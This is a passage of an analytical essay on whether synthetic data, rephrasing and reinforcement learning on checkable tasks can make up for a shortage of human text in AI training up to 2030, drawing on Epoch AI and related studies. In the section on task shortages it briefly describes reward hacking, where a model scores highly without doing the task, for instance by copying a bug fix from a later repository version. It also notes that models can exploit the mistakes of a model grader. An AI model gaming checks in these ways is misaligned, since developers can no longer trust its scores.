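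All of this evidence comes from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest used around 10^22 FLOP, roughly one 50,000th of the compute for Grok 4 and one ten-millionth of that for the projected 2030 run. The scaling law from Roberts and colleagues predicted the loss of a run 33 times larger than those used to fit it to within 1.1%, but a forecast for 2030 would have to extrapolate much further.

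### How much models can write, and at what cost

Epoch AI's "AI in 2030" bases its optimism about synthetic data partly on OpenAI's output in early 2024, when the company's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day. That would add about 36 trillion tokens a year to the stock. The June 2024 paper gives the figure as 100 billion words a day, which would be about 46 trillion tokens a year. At these rates, OpenAI would need 13 to 16 years to produce the 580 trillion tokens for one compute-optimal run in 2030.

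OpenAI's output is weak evidence either way. It has surely grown since early 2024, and a laboratory that wanted training data would generate it on purpose instead of collecting old chatbot replies. A model with a trillion parameters could write 580 trillion tokens using about 1% of 10^29 FLOP, so producing enough text takes fairly little compute. The figure for OpenAI's output also doesn't measure quality, and most replies to users weren't meant to train another model.

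Good text costs more. In August 2024 Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one. Text from the existing model would normally be too poor. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that letting a model reason step by step, at ten times the usual cost per answer, improves its output about as much as ten times more training compute would. If the existing model has N parameters, the new one has √10 × N, and the cost of generating each token relative to training on it is

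(10 × 2N) / (6 × √10 × N) ≈ 1

Generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the project's total compute. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training. Epoch AI calls its estimate very speculative. The estimate depends on the assumption that step-by-step reasoning improves ordinary prose as much as it improves answers to problems.

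Rephrasing takes much less compute, because the model only has to read a document and write another of similar length. By Roberts and colleagues' accounting, a rewriter as large as the new model adds about two-thirds to the compute used for each rewritten token, while their 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 5% when the new model has 22 billion parameters. A small rewriter may be enough. They cite *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, as finding that the benefit of a larger rewriter levels off at around 3 billion parameters.

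Even a doubling would be affordable. With training compute growing 4-5x a year, it would set a developer back by about half a year.

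## Can reinforcement learning on checkable tasks take over from text?

Rewriting gets more training data out of text that people have already produced. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks needs much less human writing, because the model's own attempts make up most of the training data.

### Learning from graded attempts

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the procedure DeepSeek used. The model takes a batch of problems and makes many attempts at each, writing out its reasoning before it answers. A grader then scores every attempt. It can run a program against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and sometimes the grader is another language model. Each score is then compared with the other scores on the same problem:

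advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Then it moves on to the next batch.

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a problem and gets 16 right, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +7.9, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every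 attempt fails, the model can't learn from problems just beyond its ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, but somebody still has to write the tests or solve the mathematics problem first. A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

### Trillions of tokens from a small set of problems

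In a footnote, "AI in 2030" estimates that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens. Epoch AI had worked out the second number earlier that year. It assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 problems per step, 64 attempts per problem and 4,000 tokens per attempt:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

DeepSeek didn't state the number of problems per step or attempts per problem, so Epoch AI took both from the company's previous work. With 512 problems per step, the total would be half as large. Even then, the model would have generated more than 10,000 tokens for every token people supplied.

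A developer can use much more compute without collecting much more human data by training a larger model, having it make more attempts at each problem, or letting each attempt run longer. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) reports that attempts were getting about five times longer each year. At that rate, longer attempts alone would use up all of the 4-5x annual growth in training compute, with no increase in the number of problems. In practice the problems would have to change, because short exercises don't need long attempts and a model stops learning from a problem once it always solves it.

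R1 also depended on a great deal of text. Its base model (the model before reinforcement learning) was V3, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens for about $5 million. The reinforcement learning cost roughly $1 million more. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning works much better when the base model is already good, since a weak model rarely produces a success to reinforce.

The reinforcement learning stage started small, so developers could expand it very quickly at first. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) calculates that growth at this pace would bring reasoning training up to the level of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about 4x a year. Epoch AI thought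 progress might slow at that point, and that a lack of suitable problems might stall it sooner. Any such forecast is rough because there is little data on how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. "AI in 2030" cites their results as early evidence that synthetic data may have limits. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how well the model does on a single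 try, while pass@256 gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

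If this holds generally, reinforcement learning is a way to get more out of what a model learned in pretraining, and a shortage of text would eventually limit it too.

One reply is that base models given hundreds of tries get some answers right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. But luck probably explains only a small part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

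Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, have a better reply, because they found a case where the base model had no successes for training to draw out. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old factory-building game, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, since every attempt scored zero. They then gave partial credit for each test passed for about 100 steps, and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for another 450 steps, after which its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

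So reinforcement learning can teach at least a narrow new skill. On a separate set of programming tasks, trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems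 were much too hard.

They also varied how much of the pretraining data put the arithmetic in a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning couldn't carry the skill over to that setting when it made up 0.1% of the data or less, but could when it made up 1%. If the same is true of large models, text has to cover a subject before reinforcement learning can build on it, but perhaps not in much depth. These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the exact 1% threshold means little for large models.

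Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average across five models. The average gain was 9.8 points when they first trained each model on worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, using only 20 per round for three rounds. However, a teacher supplied the solutions, so some of the gain may be distillation. A company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from, so it would have to pay human experts or run its own model for longer to produce the solutions.

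*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed number of tokens and getting answers right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up. Failing eight attempts is a lenient test of whether a problem was beyond the starting model, which makes the small contribution more convincing. But the starting models were already reasoning models, so they had less to gain.

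Better consistency can still give a model a new ability on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete about one attempt in a million, and a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record no successes. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete more than a third of its attempts. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which real ones aren't. Studies that use short exam problems will mostly miss this effect. They also cover only small models, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions.

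### The shortage of good tasks

If developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they will need fewer new web pages and many more good problems. For an early 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell tasks to those laboratories. Many tasks run inside an RL environment, which is software where the model works and a grader scores it. An environment might be a code repository with a failing test, or a copy of a travel website where the model must find the cheapest flat for certain dates.

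Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. These prices don't include the environment. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack.

Quality control is the main limit on supply. Sellers can find experts fairly easily, but they struggle to manage them and to make sure the experts aren't having a language model do the work. The interviewees' biggest worry was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find the corrected code in a later version of the repository. Builders have to test a grader many times to close such loopholes, even though models have become less prone to exploiting them.

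Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2-3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task therefore stops being useful once the model gets good at it. A larger model can learn more than a smaller one from the same web page, but a stronger model may learn nothing from tasks that helped its predecessor a lot. Developers have to keep replacing tasks with harder ones, which fewer people can write.

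Developers already spend a lot on tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. The table adds the cost of the compute to train on them, which Erdil and colleagues estimate at $2,400 per task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
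|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. If OpenAI spent all of it on reinforcement learning, at $2,400 of compute per task, it would need about 8 million tasks. At $1,000 each, the tasks would cost another $8 billion, which would be expensive but not impossible for a company with that compute budget.

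The $2,400 estimate deserves some caution. It comes from Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments and benefits if laboratories believe that cheap tasks waste compute. It was also a projection for a year ahead. Erdil and colleagues assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, with each task used five times. With attempts of about 100,000 tokens, the length they reported in August 2025, the same method gives $480. They are still right that if each task takes thousands of dollars of compute, saving a few hundred dollars by buying a worse one makes little sense.

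The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how many tasks a run of 10^29 FLOP would need. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, a task generates 32 million tokens per run. A million tasks would generate 32 trillion, about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. If the 2030 run trained a model with 29 trillion parameters and spent half its compute on reinforcement learning, it would need about 290 trillion generated tokens, or 9 million tasks. At $1,000 each, the tasks would cost $9 billion. For the same compute, a model a tenth of that size would need ten times as many tasks, while making attempts ten times longer would cut the number by 90%. The supply of tasks could therefore limit a run in 2030, but only if attempts stop getting longer or good tasks become much more expensive.

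Software can also generate tasks from templates, which is far cheaper than making them by hand. Sun and colleagues used puzzles from such a generator to teach their model a new skill. Erdil and colleagues expect generated tasks to be less varied than handmade ones and to teach models less, but they sell handmade tasks and so have a financial interest in that view.

### Work that is hard to check

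A million coding tasks would be a poor replacement for text if they only made models better at coding. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard method as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks", such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning from demonstrations instead. Demonstrations need no grader, but somebody has to produce them, which brings back some of the demand for human data. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) finds the standard method hard to extend to fields with open-ended answers, including physics, chemistry and finance, and proposes a more general reward.

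Even programming is only partly checkable. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some are much better designed than others. A language model can grade work against a written list of criteria, which lets developers train on reports and slides as well as code. But the grader's mistakes then affect the training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

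Some evidence suggests that the gains spread to other tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that reasoning training improved results on a wide range of common benchmarks, though by different amounts and with a lot of uncertainty. Yang's comparison is a cleaner test because the models had trained mainly on mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems for nearly every model that disclosed its mixture. In the 16 of 20 cases where the starting model usually had enough tokens to finish, reliability on physics always rose, by about 3 percentage points on average. But physics problems still have definite answers and are much closer to mathematics than negotiating a contract is. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities.

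Developers seem to be responding by making more kinds of work checkable. The interviewees expected rapid growth in checkable office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. If skills don't transfer well to other kinds of work, a developer can still build tasks for each valuable kind. That would take longer and cost more, and it works best for jobs with a clear result.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack quantity (more data like the data it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills), or coverage (data about skills that are missing from its data). Reinforcement learning helps most with quantity and quality, because a model can generate unlimited attempts at a task and some may be better than anything a person would write. It helps less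 with coverage, unless skills transfer from other tasks or someone builds the missing tasks.

In this September 2026 analysis, Forethought judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It gives no figures for this. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster in 2026 than before, but both could be true if better algorithms have more than made up for the lack of data. Forethought thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, a company automating AI research might have to create training data for most parts of the job, including the judgement needed to choose good experiments. Forethought thinks this could cause a significant delay.

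Forethought is optimistic mostly because it expects AI, once it can do AI research, to discover ways of learning that need far less data. The algorithm used to train a model often works well in other subjects, even though the trained model may not. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought expects progress to slow when AI has to produce data better than any human expert could supply, and again when it invents techniques that nobody has written about. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes.

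This is a plausible argument that data shortages would slow progress without stopping it, but it is less reassuring about the years before 2030. The better learning algorithms arrive only after AI has largely taken over AI research, and Forethought thinks a lack of data could delay that step. Until then, developers have to rely on current methods, which train models well on tasks that someone has built and graded but less reliably on everything else.
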